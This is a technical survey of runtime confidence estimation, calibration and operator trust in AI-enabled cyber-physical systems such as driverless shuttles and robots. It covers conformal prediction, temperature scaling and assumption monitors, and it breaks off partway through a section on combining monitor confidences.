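# Runtime confidence and trust calibration in AI-enabled cyber-physical systems

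## What confidence, trust and calibration mean in a system that acts physically

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on the physical world in a continuous loop. Self-driving cars, robots and some medical devices are examples. Many of these systems now contain learned components, such as object detectors, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Feng (2025), in *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls such components adaptive, uncertain and data-driven, and says their safety is harder to assure than that of traditional systems.

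Engineers cannot test a learned component on every input it will meet, so they also want an estimate, made during operation, of how likely a claim such as "there is a pedestrian ahead" is to be true. This estimate is called runtime confidence. Its human counterpart, trust calibration, means getting a person to rely on the system about as much as is justified.

### One camera frame

In a hypothetical example, a driverless shuttle carries passengers round a hospital campus at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h (all numbers in this example are illustrative). A camera feeds a learned detector, a planner chooses the path and speed, and the brakes carry out the plan. A remote operator watches the video from a control room and can order a stop.

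A pedestrian steps off the kerb 18 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 8 m/s. The camera produces a frame, which is a grid of pixel values. The detector draws a box round part of the grid and attaches a label and a number, "pedestrian, 0.91". The planner discards boxes with a number below 0.5, predicts where each remaining object will be over the next few seconds, and finds that this one will cross the shuttle's path. It commands full braking. The shuttle travels 4 metres in the half second before the brakes take effect, then another 8 metres while decelerating at 4 m/s² (speed squared over twice the deceleration, 64/8). It stops after 12 metres, 6 metres short of the pedestrian.

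Now suppose that the detector outputs "signpost, 0.88" for one second before it gets the label right. Because signposts don't move, the planner predicts no crossing and holds the shuttle's speed. The shuttle covers 8 metres in that second, which leaves 10 metres when it needs 12 to stop. It hits the pedestrian at 4 m/s, about 14 km/h, even though the brakes worked perfectly and the planner responded correctly to the label it had.

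On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019), and the software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the label several times. Each label affected where the software predicted she would go. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software predicted an object labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the neighbouring lane in the car's own direction. The system did not identify a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, more than four seconds after the radar first detected her. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that by then it was too late to brake safely.

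Even a vehicle that correctly identifies an obstacle needs distance to stop. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) relays Waymo's account that the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that account is right, a better confidence score would have changed very little.

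### Confidence, trustworthiness, trust and reliance

People run four things together when they ask whether they can "trust" the shuttle.

| Term | Meaning | On the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime confidence | An estimate, made during operation, of how likely a stated claim is to be true | The 0.91 beside "pedestrian" |
| Trustworthiness | How well the system in fact does a given task in given conditions | How often it stops in time for pedestrians on a dry afternoon |
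| Trust | A person's belief that the system will do the task, with a willingness to depend on it | The operator expects it to stop by itself |
| Reliance | What the person does: accept, check, override or switch off | The operator leaves the stop button alone and turns to another screen |

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Worn brake pads make the shuttle less trustworthy but don't change the detector's confidence score of 0.91. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as trustworthy in a scenario when it meets the user's requirements there. The paper adds that trustworthiness drifts over a system's life as sensors age and engineers make repairs and changes.

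*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, gives the standard account of trust. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the person faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which trust guides but does not fully determine. An operator may trust the automation but not use it, because she has no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a shuttle operator with six vehicles on her screens may rely on one whose detector she distrusts, because she has no attention to spare for it.

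Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's trustworthiness, and undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust) is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See link overtrust to misuse, citing the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They link distrust to disuse, citing paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

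The operator in the Tempe crash clearly relied too much on the automation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that she was looking towards her phone and looked up about one second before impact. It named her failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. But the direction of her gaze doesn't show whether she overtrusted the car or was just bored.

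*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot testbed that estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracts trustworthiness from trust, and flags overtrust when the gap exceeds a threshold. The paper acknowledges that the software observes neither quantity directly, which makes overtrust harder to detect. In the prototype, the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task, so a gap could appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to the user.

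### Two meanings of calibration

Calibration of confidence is a matter of counting. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should turn out correct. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the true one and P̂ for the stated confidence, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

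P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test can check this for every p, so engineers sort predictions into bins by stated confidence. They then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. The reliability table below does this for 1,000 of the shuttle's detections, in three equal bins.

| Stated confidence | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
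|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The last column adds up to 0.10. That is the expected calibration error, or ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n the number in all. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) still defines it over fixed bins in the same way. For high-risk uses Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is simply the worst bin's gap, here 0.12.

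A bin's average can hide large errors in some conditions. Suppose that 400 of the 500 detections in the top bin come from daylight and 100 from dusk, all with an average confidence of 0.90. If 360 of the daylight detections are correct, their accuracy matches the stated confidence, but suppose only 30 of the dusk detections are correct. Across the whole bin, 390 of 500 are correct, a gap of 0.12, yet on an evening run the detector is wrong 70% of the time at a stated confidence of 90%. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) raises two related complaints, that the user has to choose the bins and that a wildly incorrect prediction, which could be about a pedestrian, may barely change the final score.

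Calibrated confidence scores can also be useless. Of the 1,000 detections in the table, 540 were correct. A detector that assigned 0.54 to every one of them would have an ECE of zero, but the planner could not use that score to tell a real pedestrian from a shadow.

The opposite failure is accuracy with poor calibration, which Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers. They compared a 5-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network designed in 2016 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy. The researchers suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that this happens because training penalises a low probability on the right answer. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the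 penalty further only by raising its confidence. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% during a phase in which the probabilities got worse. The result shows that an accuracy score cannot replace a calibration check, although these networks are from nearly a decade ago and do not show how any particular detector behaves now.

Calibration is a looser concept for trust than for confidence. Lee and See define it as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. They plot trust against capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below it. The graph resembles a reliability diagram, but an attitude and a capability have no common unit, and no one can collect a hundred cases of "trust at 0.8" and check whether the automation succeeded in 80 of them.

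They add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Like the detector that always outputs 0.54, an operator who trusts the shuttle equally in sunshine and in fog has poor resolution, even if her trust is about right on average. Specificity is whether she trusts the right part at the right moment. For example, she might judge the brakes separately from the detector, or base her trust on the current rain rather than last month's record.

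A detector's confidence and an operator's trust can each be well calibrated without the other. An operator may ignore a well-calibrated detector. She may also have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated one, if she has learned from experience that it is right about 78% of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.90.

### Noise, lack of knowledge and unfamiliar conditions

A confidence of 0.5 can reflect noise, called aleatoric uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person may be equally unsure about both, but further study can resolve only the question about the word, which a dictionary would answer.

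The shuttle's uncertainty about a distant figure eight pixels tall in heavy rain comes mostly from noise, while its uncertainty about a person in a carnival costume of a kind absent from the training data comes mostly from ignorance. The source might not matter if the shuttle had to choose immediately between braking and driving on. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, it matters when the system can also postpone the decision, refuse to make it, or gather information. Slowing down and looking again helps with the distant figure but may not help with the person in costume.

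A model's ignorance does not always show up as low confidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that an image classifier got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

Noise and ignorance are harder to separate than the coin example suggests. Adding a laser scanner to the shuttle, for instance, would remove some of the "noise" caused by rain. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) therefore treats the distinction as a modelling decision about where to stop refining, and adds a further kind of uncertainty, about whether the variables and categories are adequate. The fatal Tempe crash involved this further kind. The software could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk, so no assignment of probabilities to the available labels could have been right about Herzberg. *Position*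 (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes that nobody can separate noise from ignorance exactly. It cites experiments in which estimates of noise identified unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of ignorance did.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that whether more data reduces ignorance depends on where the data comes from, contrary to the textbook view that more data always does. In his construction, a hidden coin flip determines the right answer in condition B but has no effect in condition A, and all the training data comes from A. Adding a million examples from A leaves the uncertainty about B at one bit, while a single example from B removes it. Similarly, data from a million more dry afternoons may barely reduce the shuttle detector's uncertainty about snow.

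Distribution shift is a difference between operating conditions and the data on which a model was trained or calibrated. It undermines the reliability table because the table describes past conditions. Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data all come from one distribution. Engineers try to contain the problem with an operational design domain, which defines the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the shuttle, these might be campus roads below 30 km/h, by day or dusk, without snow. Shift can still occur inside the domain, as when a new model of mobility scooter appears, and snow at noon can take the shuttle outside the domain in the middle of a trip.

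Operators of real fleets change these limits after incidents. In spring 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might detect standing water and slow down without stopping. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company added weather-related restrictions on the day of the first incident, before the recall. The fault was in how the vehicles responded to water they could detect, so a confidence score for water detection would not have revealed it.

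Engineers disagree about where confidence should come from and who or what should act on it. Some want each prediction to carry its own confidence, for instance through conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to build prediction sets with a chosen error rate. Others want confidence to be about the safety of the whole system, because its physical actions are what can injure people. A third group thinks no such number means much without a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some would let an informed operator decide when to rely on the system, while others want an automatic fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour such as braking to a stop, that acts without waiting for the operator. They also disagree about whether confidence estimates hold in unfamiliar conditions, whether good component scores show that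 the system is safe, and whether operators rely on a system more appropriately when it shows its confidence.

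## The view that each prediction should carry its own confidence

Some engineers want to deal with mistakes in the detector, where they start, by attaching to every output a confidence that later stages can use without correction. When the shuttle's detector labels a pedestrian "signpost, 0.88", the planner and brakes respond correctly to that label, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian. If the detector had instead output "signpost 0.55, pedestrian 0.37", the planner could have started to slow on that frame (the numbers are again illustrative).

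The estimate takes little extra computing, since the detector has done most of the work by the time it picks a label. It also arrives with each prediction, many times a second, whereas a record of near misses takes months to build up. Every later stage can use it. When confidence in an object is low, for example, the planner can leave more room and the operator's screen can highlight the object. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) argues that in robots that work beside people, later modules need a reliability estimate with each guess about what a person is about to do. The robot has to guess from the first moments of a movement, and if it commits too early it may act disruptively or unsafely. The paper also argues that accuracy alone isn't enough to judge whether the predictor is ready for use.

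Supporters can also point out that checks on the whole system often depend on the same components that make the predictions. A monitor that measures the distance to the nearest pedestrian will report nothing wrong if the detector has labelled the pedestrian a signpost.

All this assumes that the number means something, and the raw number from a neural network usually doesn't mean what it appears to.

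### Why a raw score is not a probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one unbounded number, a logit, for each label. A function known as softmax then turns the logits z into scores p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the logits for pedestrian, signpost and cyclist are 4, 1.7 and 0, softmax gives scores of 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. These scores are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but softmax would produce such numbers from any logits. The formula does not compare the scores with how often the network is right.

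Doubling all three logits raises the top score from 0.89 to 0.99 without changing the label or the network's accuracy. Guo and colleagues suspected that training inflates confidence in a similar way. Subtracting 6 from all three logits leaves the scores at 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. Softmax scores depend only on the differences between logits, so a frame that fits none of the labels can get the same score as a frame that fits one of them well.

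### Temperature, ensembles and distance

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, is the cheapest repair. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 2, the scores in the example become 0.69, 0.22 and 0.09. After training, engineers choose the T that gives the true labels the highest likelihood on labelled images the network has not seen. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted label never changes. Scaling the logits this way adds one division per label at runtime, which is negligible compared with running the network.

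A single T can't correct errors in opposite directions, though. The shuttle's detector is far less accurate at dusk than its confidence of 0.90 suggests. A temperature that lowers 0.90 to the overall accuracy of 0.78 leaves the dusk detections overconfident by 48 points and makes the daylight detections underconfident by 12. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) grants that temperature scaling calibrates very effectively, but points out that a monitor still needs a threshold. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether a confidence of 0.69 is enough to drive on.

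An ensemble gets its estimate from disagreement. In the standard version, engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting weights, run all M of them on each input, and average the results:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

Suppose five detectors give the person in the carnival costume "pedestrian" scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10, which average 0.60. Five detectors might all give a blurred figure in the rain a score of 0.60. The averages match, but the spread in the costume case suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the person. A system that keeps the spread as well as the average can treat the two frames differently.

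Ensembles need more time or more hardware than a single model. If one detector takes 20 milliseconds per frame, five run in sequence take 100, and the shuttle travels another 0.64 metres before the planner receives the result. Running them in parallel saves the time but requires about five times the hardware. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) tested a variant on a language model that planned for a robot. The variant ran the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted how often each answer came up, which took 20 times as long as a single run. In some scenarios none of the 20 runs produced the right answer, so the ensemble gave that answer a probability of zero. When all the members make the same error, they agree with each other, and averaging doesn't correct it.

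A third approach ignores the scores and measures how far an input lies from the training data. Raw pixels are a poor basis for this, because two photographs of the same sign can differ in almost every pixel. Engineers instead use an embedding, a short list of numbers from one of the network's inner layers. They compute the embeddings of the training images in advance, compute the embedding v of each new input as it arrives, and compare. If μ_y is the average embedding of the training examples with label y, one simple score is

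α(x, y) = d(v, μ_y) / min over other labels y′ of d(v, μ_y′)

where d is ordinary straight-line distance. A frame 2 units from the pedestrian average and 8 from the next nearest scores 0.25 for "pedestrian". A frame far from everything is almost equally far from every average, so its best score is close to 1.

Storing one average per label takes little memory. A finer version compares the input with the nearest individual training example of each label, so it has to store and search all the examples. On a set of traffic signs, *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) reports 0.6 milliseconds and 38 MB for the averages, against about 22 milliseconds and 1.4 GB for the individual examples.

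A distance of 0.25 is even less like a probability than a softmax score is. Distances can still rank inputs from ordinary to strange, which is enough.

### Inductive conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any score that ranks inputs. It uses past errors to choose a cut-off with a known error rate. The inductive version does the slow computation beforehand, which makes it fast enough to run on a vehicle.

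1. Hold back N labelled examples that played no part in training. The shuttle's engineers hold back 99.
2. Give each one a nonconformity score, which is high when the true label looks wrong to the network. A common choice is 1 minus the softmax score of the true label, so a real pedestrian whom the detector scored at 0.70 gets 0.30.
3. Pick an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores, and take as the threshold the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 scores and a 10% error rate, that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.85.
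4. On each new frame, keep every label whose nonconformity score is no higher than the threshold. Here that means every label with a softmax score of at least 0.15.

The labels that survive form the prediction set. A frame with "pedestrian 0.91" and nothing else above 0.15 yields the set {pedestrian}. The frame with "signpost 0.55, pedestrian 0.37" yields {signpost, pedestrian}, and a cautious planner then slows for the pedestrian. The guarantee is

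P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

The proof ranks the score of the new frame's true label together with the 99 old scores. If all 100 come independently from the same conditions, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, ignoring ties. The set misses the true label only when the new score is larger than the 90th smallest old score, which means it ranks from 91st to 100th and has a probability of 10 in 100.

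The argument does not require the network to be accurate or its scores to be calibrated. A bad network produces larger sets, and in the extreme case the set contains every label and gives the planner no information. The same method produces intervals when the network predicts a number instead of a label, and engineers have extended it to whole predicted trajectories.

The 90%, however, is an average over several things, including which examples happen to be in the calibration sample. For a particular batch of 99 examples, the true coverage will typically be within about 3 points of 90%. With 400 examples, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points. Ren and colleagues used 400 and set a slightly stricter threshold, so that the target would hold with 99% probability for their particular batch.

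It also averages over conditions. Suppose that 80% of the shuttle's frames come from daylight, where the sets contain the true label 95% of the time, and 20% from night, where they contain it only 70% of the time. Then

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90

The guarantee holds exactly, even though a pedestrian at night is six times as likely to be missing from the set as one at noon. Engineers can restore 90% coverage for both day and night by calibrating them separately, provided they have enough labelled night frames. This doesn't help with the costume or any other group that nobody thought to separate. And if winter brings more night driving than the calibration data contained, even average coverage falls below 90%. Adaptive conformal prediction is designed to correct this by moving the threshold as errors come in.

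A planner that acts when the prediction set has one label and is careful when it has several needs the error rate among single-label sets. Conformal prediction doesn't bound that rate. Suppose the guarantee allows 10% of all sets to miss the true label, and 10% do. If half the frames give two-label sets that always contain the true label and the other half give single-label sets, 20% of the single-label sets are wrong.

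### Monitors for a robot, a speaker and a traffic sign

Boursinos and Koutsoukos built a series of monitors for cyber-physical systems using this method. For each possible label, the monitor computes the share of calibration scores at least as large as the new input's score, and it keeps the label if that share exceeds ε. If one label remains, the monitor treats the prediction as confident. If several remain, it raises an alarm and requests human intervention. If none remain, it produces a separate output, because the input may resemble nothing in the training data.

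Their first monitor took its embedding from the layer just before the output of an ordinary classifier. A classifier has no particular reason to arrange that layer so that distance means dissimilarity, so they went on to train networks for this purpose. One design, the triplet network, sees three examples at a time: an anchor a, a positive example p with the same label, and a negative example n with a different one. Training reduces the loss

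max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0)

which falls to zero once the negative example is further from the anchor than the positive one by at least a margin m. Another design, the siamese network, learns from pairs in a similar way.

The 2021 paper covers three tasks. In the first, a mobile robot with 24 ultrasound sensors chooses among four movements as it follows a wall. In the second, the network identifies which of five political leaders is speaking in a one-second clip. The third uses 26,640 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives the results for the siamese network with one average embedding per label. The paper reports the share of inputs that got more than one label, but not the average size of the label sets.

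| Task | Errors at ε = 1% | Several labels at ε = 1% | Errors at ε = 2% | Several labels at ε = 2% | Time per input | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-following robot | 0.2% | 45.8% | 1.5% | 13.4% | 0.056 ms | 0.3 MB |
| Speaker recognition | 1.5% | 14.8% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 0.1 ms | 13.1 MB |
| Traffic signs | 1.2% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 0.6 ms | 38.4 MB |

Computing a confidence for each prediction is clearly fast enough, at least on the desktop computer with a graphics card that Boursinos and Koutsoukos used. It would have been too slow without an embedding, since a nearest-neighbour monitor working on the raw traffic-sign images needed 654 milliseconds per image and 8.9 GB.

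Several of the error rates exceed the chosen level, though chance could easily explain the gap in the speaker test. That test had about 750 clips, so its 1.5% error rate means about 11 errors, when the 1% target allowed seven or eight. Even so, the 1% target is not a ceiling on the error rate in each deployment.

The alarms are a bigger drawback. At a 1% error rate, the robot's monitor couldn't narrow its prediction to one movement for almost half its inputs. Raising ε removes alarms by allowing more errors. For one photograph of a 60 km/h sign, the prediction set contained the 50, 60 and 80 km/h signs when ε was below 0.4%, the 50 and 60 signs between 0.4% and 0.6%, and only the correct sign just above 0.6%. To eliminate multi-label sets for the robot, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Trusted Confidence Bounds for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, had to accept an ε of about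 9%, close to the underlying classifier's 8.8% error rate on test inputs. A monitor that must always give one answer is therefore wrong about as often as the classifier it monitors, so the method's benefit comes from cases where the system can delay its decision.

Specially trained embeddings didn't always do best either. On the traffic signs, the ordinary classifier's own embedding did best when the monitor compared each image with individual training examples, with 1% errors and no multi-label sets at ε = 1%. That version took 24 milliseconds and used 1.4 GB. When the monitor compared each image with only one average per label, the same embedding gave several labels for 72% of images. Distance training therefore helped on this task mainly by making this smaller, faster version usable. In all three tasks, the test data also came from the same collection as the calibration data, which is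 close to the best case for the guarantee.

### Robots that act on language and images

Many newer robots produce a plan or a movement instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so confidence has to attach to the plan or movement. A language model may write the plan, or a vision-language-action model may turn camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands.

In 2023, Ren and colleagues framed robot planning as multiple-choice questions. Suppose a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds an option E for "not listed here". The model then answers with a single letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter is that option's score. Conformal prediction uses 400 labelled scenarios to set a threshold and keeps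 the options that score above it. The robot carries out the option if only one remains, and asks a person which one they meant if there are several. For plans with many steps, the calibration uses the lowest score in each sequence so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

A robot arm sorting toy food had a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of trials this way, asking for help on 58% of steps, and 38% without help. In an office kitchen, where the target was 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only about three quarters of the tasks, because the guarantee depends on the arm being able to carry out the plan. A weaker language model with a strong bias towards options D and E still met the planning target but needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%, as the theory predicts.

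Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the arm can carry out any plan. Their robot's control policy proposes several movements, a learned simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. The model then picks the description that best fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option, and conformal prediction turns its scores into a set of options. If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks the user a question, such as whether the block should go left or right. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take over the movement and learns from the correction. Answering a question takes a few seconds, while demonstrating a movement takes more effort. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous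 scenarios over earlier methods without calibration. However, the approach depends on the simulator, and if it predicts a successful grasp that the real gripper would miss, a well-calibrated choice among descriptions won't reveal the error.

Vision-language-action models may produce no verbal plan at all. Some of them express each movement as a series of tokens, one for each dimension of motion, such as wrist rotation or the opening of the gripper. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, take the probability of the chosen token in each of the D dimensions and average them:

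c = (1/D) Σ_d max_k p_d(k)

They then ask whether robots that report c = 0.8 before their first movement go on to complete the task 80% of the time. Nothing in the training ensures this, because the token probabilities describe only the next movement, while c is used to predict whether the whole task will succeed. Yuan and colleagues point out that a robot may divide its probability between two equally good ways to grasp a cup, so c can be low even though either grasp would succeed. An average can also hide low confidence in the one dimension that matters, since six dimensions at 0.95 and one at 0.30 still average 0.86.

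Two of the older repairs carry over with changes. Zollo and Zemel use several wordings of the instruction instead of several networks. Another language model rephrases "pick up the coffee cup" as, for example, "grab the mug", the robot's model produces a confidence for each wording, and the software averages them. The robot still follows the original instruction. This consistently reduced calibration error across the models and tasks they tested, and it adds little delay when the hardware processes the wordings together. They also found that some action dimensions were systematically overconfident and others underconfident. A shared correction, such as a single temperature, would miss this difference, so they fit a separate curve σ(α_d p_d + β_d) for each dimension, where σ squashes its input to between 0 and 1. They ran the experiments in simulation, on models that emit tokens. Many current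 models generate smooth motion directly and have no token probabilities to average.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead train a separate predictor of error. Their robot looks up similar expert demonstrations before each movement, but this doesn't always help. In one case it retrieved the right demonstrations for putting a bowl on a cabinet and then moved the bowl away from the cabinet. The predictor learns to estimate how far the robot's movement will differ from an expert's, with each dimension of the movement scaled by how much it normally varies. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot asks an expert for the next movement.

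An estimated difference of 1.5 has no obvious meaning, so Liu and colleagues choose the threshold by running a set of complete tasks with each candidate and counting the failures. A candidate passes only if a robot whose true failure rate was at the limit would be very unlikely to fail so few times. With 200 tasks, a limit of 20% and ten candidates, 25 failures might pass but 33 would not. Although 33 failures is only 16.5%, a robot at the limit would have that few or fewer about one time in eight. Among the candidates that pass, they choose the one that makes the robot ask least often.

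In simulation, the robots met their target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the twelfth. For one of the three models, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of deciding when to ask, averaging the results over four groups of tasks.

| When the robot asks | Tasks completed | Decisions handed to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random moments | 65.5% | 49.0% |
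| When the scene looks unlike the demonstrations | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When the model's own action probabilities are spread out | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| When the learned predictor expects a large error | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The important comparison is with asking at random, since any robot does better if an expert makes half its decisions. Random help added 2.7 points, and using the confidence estimate to choose when to ask added another 6.5. Visual distance did worst of the three signals, which is a warning for distance methods generally, because a robot can still mishandle a familiar scene.

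On the longest tasks, this robot handed over two thirds of its decisions and still failed more than half the time. It met its target only because the target success rate was 40%. The "expert" was another trained policy that answered instantly, whereas a person would be slower and sometimes wrong. A robot arm at a table can hold still while it waits, but if a remote operator takes three seconds to answer the shuttle, it travels 24 metres at full speed, twice its stopping distance. A vehicle that asks for help therefore has to start slowing down before anyone replies.

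## The view that confidence should be about the safety of the whole system

An operator deciding whether to stop the shuttle wants to know whether it is about to hit someone, and she can't tell that from a detector output of "pedestrian, 0.91". At 8 m/s the shuttle needs 12 metres to stop, so it can stop in time for a pedestrian 18 metres ahead but not for one 10 metres ahead, although the detector may output 0.91 for both. If wet leaves halve the braking, the stopping distance grows to 20 metres and the first pedestrian is in danger too (these numbers, like all those about the shuttle, are illustrative). The detector can also make errors that don't affect safety, such as labelling a pedestrian on the far side of a lawn as a cyclist.

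Some engineers conclude that confidence should be in a claim about the whole vehicle, such as "the shuttle will keep clear of everyone for the next four seconds". Whether that claim is true depends on the brakes, the planner and the road surface as well as the detector. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues point out in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2022) that many existing monitors don't make such claims. If a monitor flags an image of a stop sign as unlike the training data, it is unclear how much this weakens a guarantee that the car won't collide.

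One way to quantify confidence in the whole vehicle's safety is to start from a proof of safety and estimate whether the proof still applies. Another is to predict the vehicle's path over the next few seconds and bound the prediction's error.

### Confidence in the assumptions of a proof

Engineers can sometimes prove before deployment that a vehicle with a neural-network controller will stay safe. They write equations for how the vehicle moves and what its sensors measure, and a program computes a region that contains every state the vehicle could reach from a given set of starting points. If no state in the region is a collision, the modelled vehicle is safe. The real vehicle is safe too, as long as it starts from one of those points, moves as the equations predict, and has sensors no worse than the proof assumes. When one of these assumptions fails, the guarantee no longer holds, and repeating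 the proof on board is usually too slow.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2021), proposed to monitor the assumptions instead. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor. It has a side sonar to track the pipe and a front sonar to find obstacles, with learned components to interpret both and a neural network to steer. It must follow the pipe at a constant distance and avoid obstacles without losing the pipe. The proof makes these assumptions, among others:

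- A1: the vehicle is in a state from which the proof succeeded.
- A2: it moves as the equations predict, within an error limit.
- A3: the measured distance to an obstacle is accurate within a limit.
- A4: the measured distance and heading to the pipe are accurate within limits.
- A5: the detector misses no obstacle.
- A6: the detector reports no obstacle that isn't there.

A strong current can break A2, and murky water can break A3 to A6. But not every assumption matters all the time. While the detector reports an obstacle, the vehicle can't be missing it, so A5 drops out. While it reports none, A6 drops out, and so does A3, because the controller isn't using an obstacle distance. If D means "the detector reports an obstacle", the proof applies when

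(not D and A1 and A2 and A4 and A5) or (D and A1 and A2 and A3 and A4 and A6)

The paper's printed formula swaps A5 and A6, but its explanation supports this version. Requiring all six assumptions at every moment would also be safe but would lower the confidence unnecessarily.

The vehicle can't check these assumptions directly. A3, for example, limits the difference between the true distance and the measured one, and the vehicle never observes the true distance. Each monitor therefore outputs the probability that its assumption holds. One way to compute this probability is with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the vehicle's true state. The filter gives more weight to guesses that fit recent measurements, and the monitor's confidence is the share of the total weight on guesses for which the assumption holds.

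### Combining the confidences

Suppose the shuttle's proof needs two assumptions, that the road has enough grip and that the detector misses nobody within 20 metres. Their monitors output 0.9 and 0.8, and both are well calibrated. If the assumptions fail independently, the probability that both hold is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

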